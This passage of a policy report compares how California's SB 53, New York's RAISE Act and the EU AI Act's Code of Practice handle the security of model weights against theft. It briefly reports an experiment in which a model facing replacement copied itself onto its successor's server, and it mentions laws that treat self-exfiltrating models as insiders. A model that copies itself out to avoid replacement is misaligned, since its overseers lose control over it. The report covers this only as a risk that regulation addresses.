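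They also cited an earlier catalogue of ways to protect weights, and noted that outsiders could not tell whether the leading companies used some of the measures, such as insider-threat detection. The description fits RAND's 2024 study. They cited the G7 Code of Conduct and the Seoul commitments as evidence that securing weights had become a global priority. The companies' voluntary promises were therefore part of the case for disclosure before Wiener put the clause in his bill.

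Elsewhere in the report, Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments should act on security before a technology's early design choices become hard to reverse, which could also support early rules on weights. Their example was the internet, whose designers built its first protocols for a small, trusted community. They wrote that the security flaws remained after the network had grown far beyond that community, and that the consequences included hacks that exposed millions of security-clearance records.

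The report also contains evidence that could support the catastrophic-misuse argument. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence of AI helping novices with biological and other weapons had grown since their March draft. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. A reader could easily conclude that such a model would be dangerous if stolen, but they do not draw that conclusion in their paragraph on security.

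### The clause enters the bill

The Senate approved SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, before the bill contained the weight-security clause. According to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the full Senate, later Assembly amendments added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The bill's title in July still reflected its earlier contents, which were whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The unanimous vote is therefore not evidence of what senators thought of weight security.

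The text of 8 July included the clause. A large developer would have to publish a "safety and security protocol", later called the frontier AI framework, describing how the developer secured unreleased weights. The wording closely follows the California Report's.

| Date | Text | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Companies' promise to invest in security for "proprietary and unreleased model weights" |
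| June 2025 | California Report | Disclosure of how well developers protect unreleased weights from exfiltration by people inside or outside the company |
| 8 July 2025 | SB 53 | "Specific detail" on the developer's cybersecurity practices, and on how it secures unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer |
| 5 September 2025 | SB 53 | How the developer "approaches" cybersecurity practices that secure unreleased weights from the same things |

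The report's paragraph mentioned only exfiltration, and the bill's drafters usefully added "modification". The addition fits the report's point about dependence better than the report's own wording does, since someone who alters a model can harm everyone who relies on it.

California lets outside groups formally sponsor a bill, and SB 53 had three such sponsors: Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In a letter reproduced in the July analysis, Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that the requirement on cybersecurity policies, among others, directly mirrored the report's recommendations. They added that the bill required little of large companies compared with what those companies were already doing voluntarily. The legislature's draft findings likewise noted that developers had already committed to creating safety and security protocols.

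The dates, the wording and the sponsors' account strongly suggest that the clause came from the California Report and, through it, from the companies' earlier promises. The report's reason for the clause had less visible influence. Committee staff described the clause as a summary of the safeguards that protect weights, but did not explain why weights needed protecting.

### The objection that weakened the clause

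The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups objected to the July clause, arguing that a detailed public account of how a company secures its weights would help attackers. They compared this to a bank publishing the positions of its security cameras and the routines of its guards. They also cited the California Report, which had advised caution about disclosing specific vulnerabilities.

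By September, Wiener had removed the words "specific detail", so a developer had only to describe how it "approaches" the listed subjects. He had also narrowed the clause to the cybersecurity practices that protect weights. The July version had also covered the developer's cybersecurity practices in general. The business groups thanked him in their next letter for changing the level of detail. That letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September.

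Opponents who wanted companies to reveal less raised a specific objection, the clause was changed to match it, and a note of thanks followed. This is fairly good evidence that the objection mattered, and it is the clearest case in these papers of an argument about thieves changing the clause. The opponents referred to "would be attackers" and did not connect them with any country.

The objection had some force, but the legislature could have addressed it another way. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested that developers could disclose some information only to a government agency or a trusted auditor. Wiener took this approach with developers' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. The July bill required developers to publish them, while the September bill instead has large developers send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. He could have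 done the same with detailed security plans, so that the state could judge how a company protects its weights without revealing those protections to thieves. The analyses do not explain why he didn't.

The July bill required developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocols. The September text added "comply with", which made the duty to follow the framework explicit, even though companies could now write their security plans in more general terms.

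### How theft stopped being reportable in itself

Under the July draft, any unauthorized access, change or copying involving a model's weights was a critical safety incident. The developer had to report it to the Attorney General within 15 days, even if no one had been hurt.

The July draft would have required the developer to tell the state about the hypothetical theft by a foreign intelligence service. Amendments that Wiener accepted at the July hearing would also have let the Attorney General pass the report to the federal government. The September text required a report of the same theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

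Committee staff listed the injury requirement for stolen weights among several changes made to address "opposition concerns", and described it as limiting certain categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They did not name anyone who had asked for it. The business groups had criticized the reporting rules in July for other reasons. They argued that a developer could not report on incidents involving versions of its model that other companies controlled, and they wanted clearer reporting triggers and more time to investigate. Their letter, as reproduced in the July analysis, contains no request for an injury requirement for stolen weights.

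The change may have been made partly to shorten the list of incidents to report and make it more consistent. The July text required a developer to report losing control of a model only if this caused death, injury or property damage. In September, Wiener removed property damage from that category and applied the same wording, "death or bodily injury", to stolen weights. If the aim was consistency, whoever proposed the change may not have thought much about espionage. This is a guess, as the papers do not show who proposed it or why.

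The concession should have troubled people convinced by either argument, especially those who feared Chinese theft. Neither committee analysis records anyone defending the July version. The bill's supporters had little time to do so, because the amendments appeared less than a week before the hearing. Staff warned that some groups might not have updated their positions. Wiener may also have thought the earlier version worth defending but given it up to get the bill passed.

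Other September changes also affected what the law would do about a stolen model.

- The July definition of a dangerous capability included helping with a cyberattack. The September text added the condition that the model act without meaningful human oversight. Here the business groups had complained that ordinary software could already "assist in a cyberattack".
- At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to yearly independent audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their protocols. The September text has none, so no outside inspector would routinely check a company's security against its plan.
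- Contractors lost the protection that the July bill gave to whistleblowers, including outside testers who might notice that a company was guarding its weights badly.

The changes to penalties were less one-sided. The July amendments allowed fines of up to $10 million for a repeated, knowing violation that endangered people, while the final text in September set the maximum at $1 million. But under the July scale, a developer that endangered people without knowing it was breaking the law would have paid at most $100,000. A company that carelessly failed to follow its own security plan could therefore face a larger fine under the final text.

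Wiener also moved incident reports from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services, but this is only weak evidence that lawmakers were relying on the misuse argument. In July, staff had questioned whether the Attorney General could respond quickly to an imminent threat, and gave the example of a developer discovering that its model had helped someone make a bioweapon. But the emergency office also houses the state's cybersecurity centre, as the Senate Rules Committee notes, so it would be a sensible place to report a hacking operation too.

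### The reasons supporters gave

The main statement of purpose is a finding in the law, lettered (k) in the July draft and (j) in the enacted text. The legislature declared that there was growing evidence of catastrophic risks from both "malicious uses and malfunctions". Its three examples were AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control. Wiener used the same examples in his July statement to the committee, quoting the California Report, and the sponsors described them as the risks SB 53 aimed to address.

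All three examples concern what a model might do or help someone do. A stolen model could be used for the first two, so the weight-security clause has an obvious role in preventing misuse, although the finding does not mention theft. None of the findings in the July draft refers to a foreign rival or to the loss of an American lead. One finding states that California leads the world in AI, but the legislature did not connect this with protecting models from theft.

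Committee staff gave members a longer account of the dangers. They described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and an experiment in which drug-design software generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. They also warned that criminals and "state-sponsored actors" could use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, but they did not discuss how states might get hold of a model.

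Two passages in the staff's account come close to an argument for protecting weights. In one, staff explained that people can easily alter open models for harmful purposes, while closed models are harder to misuse. Stealing a closed model would therefore remove some of that protection, but staff did not draw this conclusion. The other passage describes an experiment in which a model due for replacement copied itself onto the computer meant for its successor. This is the closest example to weight theft in the staff's list of dangers, but it belongs under loss of control.

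Neither the staff nor the sponsors asked how much a stolen model would add to what people can already download, although the misuse argument depends on the answer. The California Report had recommended a related test of whether AI creates risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. The September text partly adopts this test by excluding risks from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the information comes from a source other than a foundation model. Lawmakers therefore did not have to compare frontier models with open-weight models, only with sources such as libraries and search engines.

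Anthropic gave a different reason for supporting the bill in its letter, which the September analysis reproduces. The company wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It preferred disclosure to the technical mandates of SB 1047. It also warned that, without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This is the codification explanation in a company's own words. A company could plausibly want its promises made binding because its competitors would then have to keep theirs too.

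The letter, as printed, does not mention model weights, cybersecurity or China. It describes the required frameworks only as accounts of how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic's endorsement therefore shows support for the bill's general design, but not that anyone at the company thought the weights clause was important.

Anthropic had also influenced the bill's scope before endorsing it. In July, Wiener agreed to cover only developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue. Committee staff noted that Anthropic had recently used that figure in its proposal for transparency rules. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million.

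### Where China appears

China does come up in the papers behind SB 53, but in other roles than that of a thief.

| Who mentioned it | What they used it for |
|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, in the California Report | China as one of many governments making AI policy; Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent as makers of leading models; DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build influential and possibly risky models |
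| Committee staff, in July and September | DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model, without mentioning China |
| The business groups, in July and September | DeepSeek as a reason not to base the law on the size of the developer |
| The business groups, in September | A warning that "foreign adversaries", among others, might get hold of the risk summaries that developers send to the state; they named no country |

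The business groups cited China the most, and they did so to criticize the bill. They quoted the California Report's remark about DeepSeek to argue that a law limited to large developers would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. Legislators would learn from this that a Chinese company had built a strong model of its own, which gives little reason to worry about weight theft.

Their warning about foreign adversaries is closer to the Chinese-theft argument, but it concerned documents held by the state, and they offered it as a reason to give the state less information. Chamber of Progress, another industry group that opposed the bill, argued that uncertainty about liability could push AI development out of California or abroad.

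In the letters that staff reproduced, the bill's supporters did not mention China. The long list of registered supporters includes AI safety groups, labour unions and children's advocates, but no defence or intelligence organisation. The omission is evidence of the case they made in Sacramento, but much weaker evidence of what they privately feared, because an advocate might save arguments about China for federal officials, who have the power to act on them. The division of powers between the states and Washington does not fully explain the omission, because Newsom's veto message had made national security a respectable subject for state legislators. The supporters may have had a better argument for that audience. The governor's own experts had just written about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and quoting them back to him was an obvious way to avoid a second veto.

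### What the votes can show

The bill passed the Assembly's privacy committee by 10 votes to 0 in July, when it still made every theft of weights reportable. The full Assembly approved the much narrower September version by 45 to 7 on 12 September. That count comes from the Senate Rules Committee's analysis, which the committee issued that night, before a roll call was available. The bill then returned to the Senate, which had to agree to the Assembly's amendments before Newsom could sign it.

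Senators had little reason to think about model weights at that point, because the analysis for their vote does not mention them. Its closest reference is the phrase "cybersecurity policies" in the sponsors' letter, and its summary of the frameworks leaves out the list of subjects they must cover. It also reprints an outdated statement from Wiener's office in which incident reports still go to the Attorney General. A senator could have learned about the clause from the bill itself or from a colleague, but someone relying on this analysis would have thought the bill covered only transparency, whistleblowers and CalCompute.

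Assembly members were better informed, since the privacy committee's analyses describe both the clause and the rule on stolen weights. But they voted on the whole bill, and nobody in these papers argued against protecting weights. Opponents objected to how much a company would have to reveal.

The legislature's declared purpose was to prevent catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The clause entered the bill because the California Report had recommended disclosure on a subject where companies had already made promises. Nothing in the committee papers suggests that fear of Chinese theft persuaded anyone to support the clause. The papers also do not show that fear of misuse won votes for it, because no supporter quoted in them argued for it on that ground.

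## New York's RAISE Act: the text signed in 2025, the text that takes effect, and the reasons given

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. The signed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to protect their models from "sophisticated actors" and to report some thefts before anyone was harmed. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) repeals those duties and adopts California's wording on model weights. The amended text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

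Hochul signed the first text knowing that it would be replaced. A New York governor can sign a bill in return for a promise that legislative leaders will introduce a second one, called a chapter amendment, with agreed changes, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The first text, which was stronger, was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, so it may technically have applied for eight days.

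### The security duty in the signed text

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and carry out a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" for the models within the developer's control. These protections had to be enough, if they worked, to "appropriately reduce the risk" of unauthorized access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors".

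The signed text does not define that last phrase, and California's SB 53 has nothing comparable. An intelligence service is plainly a sophisticated actor, but a large crime syndicate might be one too, so the phrase doesn't show that the drafters had China in mind. If it includes intelligence services, it points to SL4 on RAND's scale. The word "reasonable" suggests a lower standard, because a court would probably consider what other developers were doing, and the available estimates put most of them at SL3 or below.

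The clause still set a standard that the state could enforce. In California, a developer can satisfy the law by honestly describing weak security and then providing it. New York's Attorney General could have argued that the protections were not reasonable, even if the developer had done everything it described. The signed text also let her office and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services demand the protocol before anything went wrong, with no redactions except those required by federal law.

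New York's clause also covered more kinds of intrusion. It applied to unauthorized access and misuse as well as to the copying or alteration of weights, so it would have covered a breach like the one reported at Anthropic, in which outsiders used a model without permission. It also avoided the uncertainty over California's word "unreleased", because a company that sells access to a model still controls it.

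The act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models, whatever its revenue. This included well-funded start-ups with few customers, which California's framework duty misses. A frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The act also covered a smaller model made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation", if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Covering distilled models mattered for theft because they are usually smaller files, and limits on how fast data leaves a data centre work best on very large files. A thief might therefore prefer the distilled model.

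The signed text required a developer to have its protocol in place only before deployment, which included using the model for ordinary work inside the company but excluded training and evaluation. This left a gap during testing, when a thief could take a finished model that the act did not yet require the developer to protect. An earlier draft printed by the New York State Senate had partly closed this gap by requiring a company to have written security protections before it began training its first qualifying model, but the June text dropped that requirement.

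"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. The harm also had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. As under California's law, a Chinese firm that stole a model to sell a cheap chatbot would not have caused the kind of harm the act addressed.

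The definition also limited when harm caused by other people, such as thieves who stole a model, would count. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the other person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities. It also had to be the case that better design, "security measures" or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Harm from a weapon that a terrorist made using a badly guarded model could meet all these conditions. The May draft had used a looser test and did not mention security measures. The June wording links poor security to catastrophic misuse more clearly than any other text in either state's legislation.

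### When a theft was a safety incident

The signed text gave a large developer 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the Attorney General and the homeland security division. Any known case of critical harm qualified. So could four other kinds of event:

- a frontier model acting on its own, without a request from a user
- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
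- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a frontier model

These events were reportable only if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A developer that wanted to keep quiet about a theft could argue that the theft shows only that someone has the model, and that nothing yet suggests they plan to make a weapon with it.

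That reading is too narrow for the most capable models. If the developer's tests had shown that a model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, those results would be evidence that its theft raises the risk of such a weapon. The risk rises whatever the thief intends, because the thief can remove the safeguards and pass the file on. The developer would have a stronger case for not disclosing the theft if the model were valuable but had no dangerous abilities.

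The condition therefore follows the misuse argument. Someone who accepted the Chinese-theft argument would want to know about both thefts, since either could reduce American developers' lead. But under the signed text the state did not have to wait for an injury, so officials would have heard about the more dangerous thefts in time to prepare.

The list also included the "escape" of weights, which covers a model that copies itself out of the company. California's clause on "internal or external parties" does not easily cover that case.

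### What the replacement changes

The new clause on weights matches item (7) of SB 53 word for word. Most of the surrounding provisions also resemble California's, though New York kept some of its own requirements.

| | Text signed in December 2025 | Text in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must plan for security | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
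| What they must protect | Frontier models in their control, including some distilled ones | Unreleased weights of frontier models |
| Against whom | Anyone, "including sophisticated actors" in substance | "Internal or external parties" |
| Standard of protection | Reasonable | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| Theft that has injured nobody | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable |
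| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General and homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders under the act | Yes | No |

Because of the revenue threshold, New York's law has the same gap for start-ups as California's. The replacement text also omits the separate rule on distilled models, so the law does not cover a small model with nearly the abilities of a frontier model if its own training used fewer than 10^26 operations.

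The two texts differ most on theft. Under the replacement, as in California, unauthorized access to weights or their exfiltration is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, starting as soon as they have grounds for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A theft that has injured nobody does not trigger this deadline.

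Losing the power to seek court orders may matter more than the smaller fines. Under the signed text, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to make a company repair its security. The replacement provides only for civil penalties, so an Attorney General who wanted an order would have to rely on other laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the reduced penalties are closer to California's.

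New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the security of its weights, restoring a requirement that Senator Wiener had given up in California. California's law asks how the developer "approaches" the subject. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had argued that such detail would help attackers. To address that concern, New York lets developers redact what they must to protect their cybersecurity, so a company could write a detailed plan and publish little of it. The replacement text no longer gives officials an express right to read the unredacted version, although the developer must keep that version for five years.

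The new office could change this. It may write regulations, a power that Pozza, Scott and White list among the features of the law, and may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The replacement text gives the example of sending frameworks to the office. The office might also try to require reports of thefts that have injured nobody. A developer would object that a regulator cannot rewrite the legislature's definition of a critical safety incident. The office could fairly answer that the legislature expressly allowed it to consider "additional" reporting. New York could therefore close the gap on theft without passing another law, whereas Californian officials have no equivalent power under SB 53.

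Large developers must pay for the office and file a statement with it every two years, naming their main owners and three contacts for officials. The replacement text attaches no consequence to foreign ownership, though a lawmaker worried about foreign influence might still welcome the list of owners. The Department of Financial Services regulates banks and insurers and is neither an emergency service nor a counterintelligence agency, so the choice of regulator supports neither of the main arguments for weight security.

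The replacement also lacks a whistleblower chapter. The May draft had one that protected contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees, but the June text omitted it. A security engineer in New York who wanted to report careless handling of weights would have to rely on other laws for protection.

### The test case under both texts

Under the signed text, a developer whose unreleased model was copied by a foreign intelligence service would have faced two difficult arguments about its duties. The first would be over whether the model had been deployed. The security duty applied if the developer's staff were already using the model in their ordinary work, but had not begun for that model if they were only testing it.

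Where the duty applied, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer's protections were not reasonable. The theft alone would not prove this, because some state operations can defeat very good security. But the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had planned only for criminals. The act required it to consider sophisticated actors, and a plan that left out intelligence services, the most obvious ones, would look inadequate.

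The developer would probably have had to report the theft within 72 hours if the model had dangerous abilities. It would have had to give the Attorney General and the homeland security division the date, a brief account of the facts and the reason the incident qualified. The act did not require it to tell the federal government. A developer that failed to report could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation.

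The result under the replacement is nearly the same as under SB 53. The developer need not report the theft, and it has broken the security duty only if it failed to follow its own framework. If someone later used the stolen copy to injure people, the developer would have 72 hours to report, starting when it had reason to connect the injury to the theft. The new office could then pass the report to federal agencies but would not have to.

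### How the bill changed before it passed

Alex Bores, an Assembly member from Manhattan, wrote the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced it in the Senate. Both are Democrats. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade. He told Tech Brew (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, 2025) that he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024. They returned comments, and he circulated another draft in December. The sponsors published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June.

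These dates show that New York's original clause did not come from the California Report, which appeared in June 2025, or from SB 53, which had no weight-security clause until July. A likelier model is SB 1047, which was before California's legislature when Bores wrote his first draft and which Newsom later vetoed. Both bills required developers to have safeguards and used a $100 million training-cost threshold. New York's May draft also included independent audits, as SB 1047 did.

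The reference to sophisticated actors was in the first version the New York State Senate printed, in March, and did not change in either round of amendment. Bores and Gounardes were willing to drop other provisions during those months, so they may have kept this one because they valued it, or it may have attracted little resistance. The drafts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

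A joint letter published by the R Street Institute (2025) in May criticized the audits by section number and warned that the bill would harm New York's technology sector. The June text had no audits. The letter probably contributed to their removal, though companies had also been sending Bores comments in private. Without audits, nobody outside a company would routinely check whether it guarded its model weights as it had promised.

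### What opponents said

Opponents mostly objected to the burden on developers and to a separate New York rule. In June, NetChoice (2025), a technology trade association, asked Hochul to veto the bill. It argued mainly that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws, punish developers for other people's misuse, create vague liability, "stifle American innovation" and compel speech in violation of the First Amendment.

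NetChoice's view that the law should pursue the malicious actor when someone else misuses a model bears directly on theft. But a state can rarely sue a foreign intelligence service successfully, and it cannot recover the stolen copy. The developer is the only party that a New York court can readily reach and that could have prevented the theft. The signed text also dealt with part of the objection by limiting when a developer's activities counted as causing harm that someone else inflicted.

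"American innovation" is the closest of these points to an argument about competition with China, though without a named competitor. Other opponents spoke of competition between places in the United States. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, told legislative leaders on 10 June that the bill would undermine New York's position as a centre of AI work. The R Street Institute's letter likewise began with the state's technology sector.

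Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* raised a different concern, that the Attorney General would have wide discretion to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". This was a fair criticism of the signed text, which never defined the phrase. The replacement text removed the standard, along with the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* had listed that ban among the bill's four main safeguards.

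The loss also affected weight security indirectly. Under the signed text, "deploying" a model included making it available for others to copy, so a company could have broken the law by publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model. The text therefore guarded against a dangerous model reaching the public through theft, accident or the developer's own choice, as one would expect from drafters worried about misuse by anyone.

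Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores for The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, gave the fear of falling behind China as one reason the United States had no meaningful law on frontier models. He called the concern real but still supported minimum standards. The concern was an argument against slowing American developers, which is separate from the claim that China will steal their models. The interview also touched on state attackers, in a segment of less than a minute listed as "Addressing Sophisticated State Actors", but a state can be the thief in either of the main arguments for weight security.

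### The sponsors' reasons

Gounardes (2025) came closest to arguing explicitly for weight security. On the day the bill passed, he warned in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that AI "in the wrong hands" posed catastrophic risks. He said companies would have to disclose serious incidents, such as when a dangerous model "is stolen by a malicious actor". No supporter in California's committee papers had connected theft with misuse so directly.

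Gounardes supported the warning with OpenAI's assessment that its latest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat and was close to being able to help novices. He did not ask how much of an advantage a thief would have over someone using an open-weight model, a comparison also missing from the case for the bill's counterparts in California.

In this release, Gounardes cited China as a place where people had misused American AI. He mentioned the surveillance of citizens there alongside scams originating in Cambodia and a "global cybercrime network". He did not say that anyone had stolen the models involved, and he did not mention America's lead in AI. The example might still have persuaded a legislator already worried about China.

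The sponsors gave similar reasons on other occasions. In August, Gounardes and Bores warned of cyberattacks, bioweapons and severe financial crimes (Gounardes, 2025, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*). In May, they had argued that a ten-year ban on state AI laws would leave residents exposed to systems that could "fail, discriminate, manipulate, and cause real harm" (Gounardes, 2025, *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*). Neither statement mentioned China or the theft of models.

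Bores told Tech Brew that powerful AI research could cause significant harm "if misused or done unsafely", and that states had to protect their citizens because the federal government had not acted. In *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025), he and Wayne Spence, the president of a public employees' union, also gave public protection as the reason for the bill. By then Bores was running for Congress, and he said AI policy helped him stand out from the other candidates. His account in November was therefore partly a campaign message, though it agrees with what he and Gounardes had said before the legislature voted.

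The sponsors also used the companies' existing promises. Gounardes said in June that many large developers had already committed to safety plans, and that a law would remove the temptation to cut corners. Bores called the regulation light because each company would design its own plan and keep to it. In August both sponsors cited the companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as proof that developers could comply. These arguments that the bill was manageable and fair could reassure a legislator who already wanted to prevent misuse, but none of them is a reason to guard weights.

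The bill passed both chambers with support from both parties, according to the Reason Foundation. The sponsors' press releases suggest that they presented theft as a route to catastrophic misuse. Members may have heard other reasons in debate or in private, and it is unknown how many votes the theft argument won.

### Why the replacement copied California

Hochul's demands determined the clause that takes effect in 2027. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's law or veto it. Bores then negotiated a compromise that adopted much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions. Hochul wrote in her signing memo that she was signing the bill "on the basis of this agreement" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

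The drafters followed California closely, even in the findings. The legislature declared that New York leads the world in AI, as California's legislature had declared of its own state. It listed wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, though wildfires are more of a concern in California than in New York. It described catastrophic risks only in general terms and said that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. The findings do not mention stolen models or foreign rivals.

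Matching laws let a company that operates in both states write one framework, and they give legislators an answer to the complaint about a patchwork. Bores accepted part of that complaint. He told Tech Brew that 50 different sets of rules would be bad if they lasted forever, and that he hoped state laws would lead to a federal standard. On The Cognitive Revolution, he described using the same method in an earlier bill, which limited companies' claims to their employees' inventions. He had copied California's rule exactly, and the industry supported the bill because it created no extra work.

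The federal government may have added to the pressure. President Trump had ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed. If New York's law was close to California's, New York would not be alone in defending such a law in court. This is only a possible motive. New York still kept some differences, and Pozza and colleagues criticize the law for creating another unique state standard, in tension with the administration's efforts.

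New York's weight-security clause therefore has its present form because California had already adopted it, a reason separate from both main arguments. A governor who had never thought about stolen models would have ended up with the same wording by asking for a law that matched California's. The clause is also not independent evidence of what American legislators feared, since its wording came from SB 53 and, before that, the California Report.

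The terms of the bargain give some indication of priorities. The sponsors' statement at the signing, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), listed what New York had added to California's law, including the new office, detailed safety plans, faster reporting and higher fines for repeat violations. It also said that developers would have to use cybersecurity "to prevent model theft". It did not mention that developers would no longer have to report a theft to the state until someone died or was injured, or that they would no longer have to plan for sophisticated actors.

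A negotiator most worried about Chinese espionage would have fought hard for those two provisions. So would one most worried about catastrophic misuse, because an early report of a theft gives the authorities their best chance to prepare. The outcome doesn't show whether Bores and Gounardes fought for the provisions and lost or gave them up to save something else. Either way, the wish to match California outweighed both arguments for weight security in the final bargain.

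In November 2025, Bores mentioned that Illinois, Massachusetts, Vermont and Colorado were already working on similar laws. Illinois acted next, when its governor signed the AI Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

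## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require on model security

In 2024, more than a year before California or New York acted, the European Union included in its AI Act a duty to secure the most capable AI models. The duty is one short clause, and the longer Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how a developer can meet it. The Code specifies attackers that a developer must plan for and sets a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights, while California's law and New York's amended law do neither.

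### A binding clause and a voluntary code

Article 55(1)(d) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, such as the data centres that hold them. The Act does not define "adequate". These providers must also test their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin.

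The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and that can spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so start-ups have to secure their frontier models too.

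The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out its security rules in the Safety and Security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account at the time of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, while other providers must prove compliance some other way.

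Signing the Code does not guarantee immunity, because its opening objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could in principle find that a company had followed every measure and still broken Article 55(1)(d), though it would then have to explain why it had endorsed the Code.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the dates for general-purpose models did not change.

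### The attackers a signatory must plan for

Under Commitment 6 of the chapter, a signatory promises adequate security for a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. This avoids the doubt about California's word "unreleased", because the commitment covers models that a company sells access to and retired models that it keeps on its servers.

The commitment is meant to keep the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level. Theft therefore matters because of the harm that might follow, and the Code requires every signatory to examine four such harms: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

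The Code's four specified risks do not include losing a technological lead. The Code lists "economic security" among examples of further risks for signatories to consider, and someone who accepted the argument about Chinese theft might cite that phrase. But the harm must have a significant impact on the EU market, and a cheap chatbot built on a stolen model might mainly lower prices there.

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to write a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The company must include two groups:

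- **Non-state external attackers.** The glossary describes an operation by the equivalent of ten experienced professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.
- **Insiders.** These include senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. The term also covers AI models that copy themselves out, and accidental leaks.

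The external attacker closely matches the one RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The attacker in the draft SL5 standard has a hundred times as many experts and roughly a thousand times the budget.

The company must also cover "other expected threat actors", and it decides who they are. Foreign intelligence services would fall into this category, since the Code's definition of external attackers is limited to non-state groups. But a signatory can't ignore states at will, because its security goal has to reflect its models' current and expected capabilities, and it must interpret every measure in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. A company whose model could help disable a power grid would have trouble claiming that it expected no state to try to steal the model.

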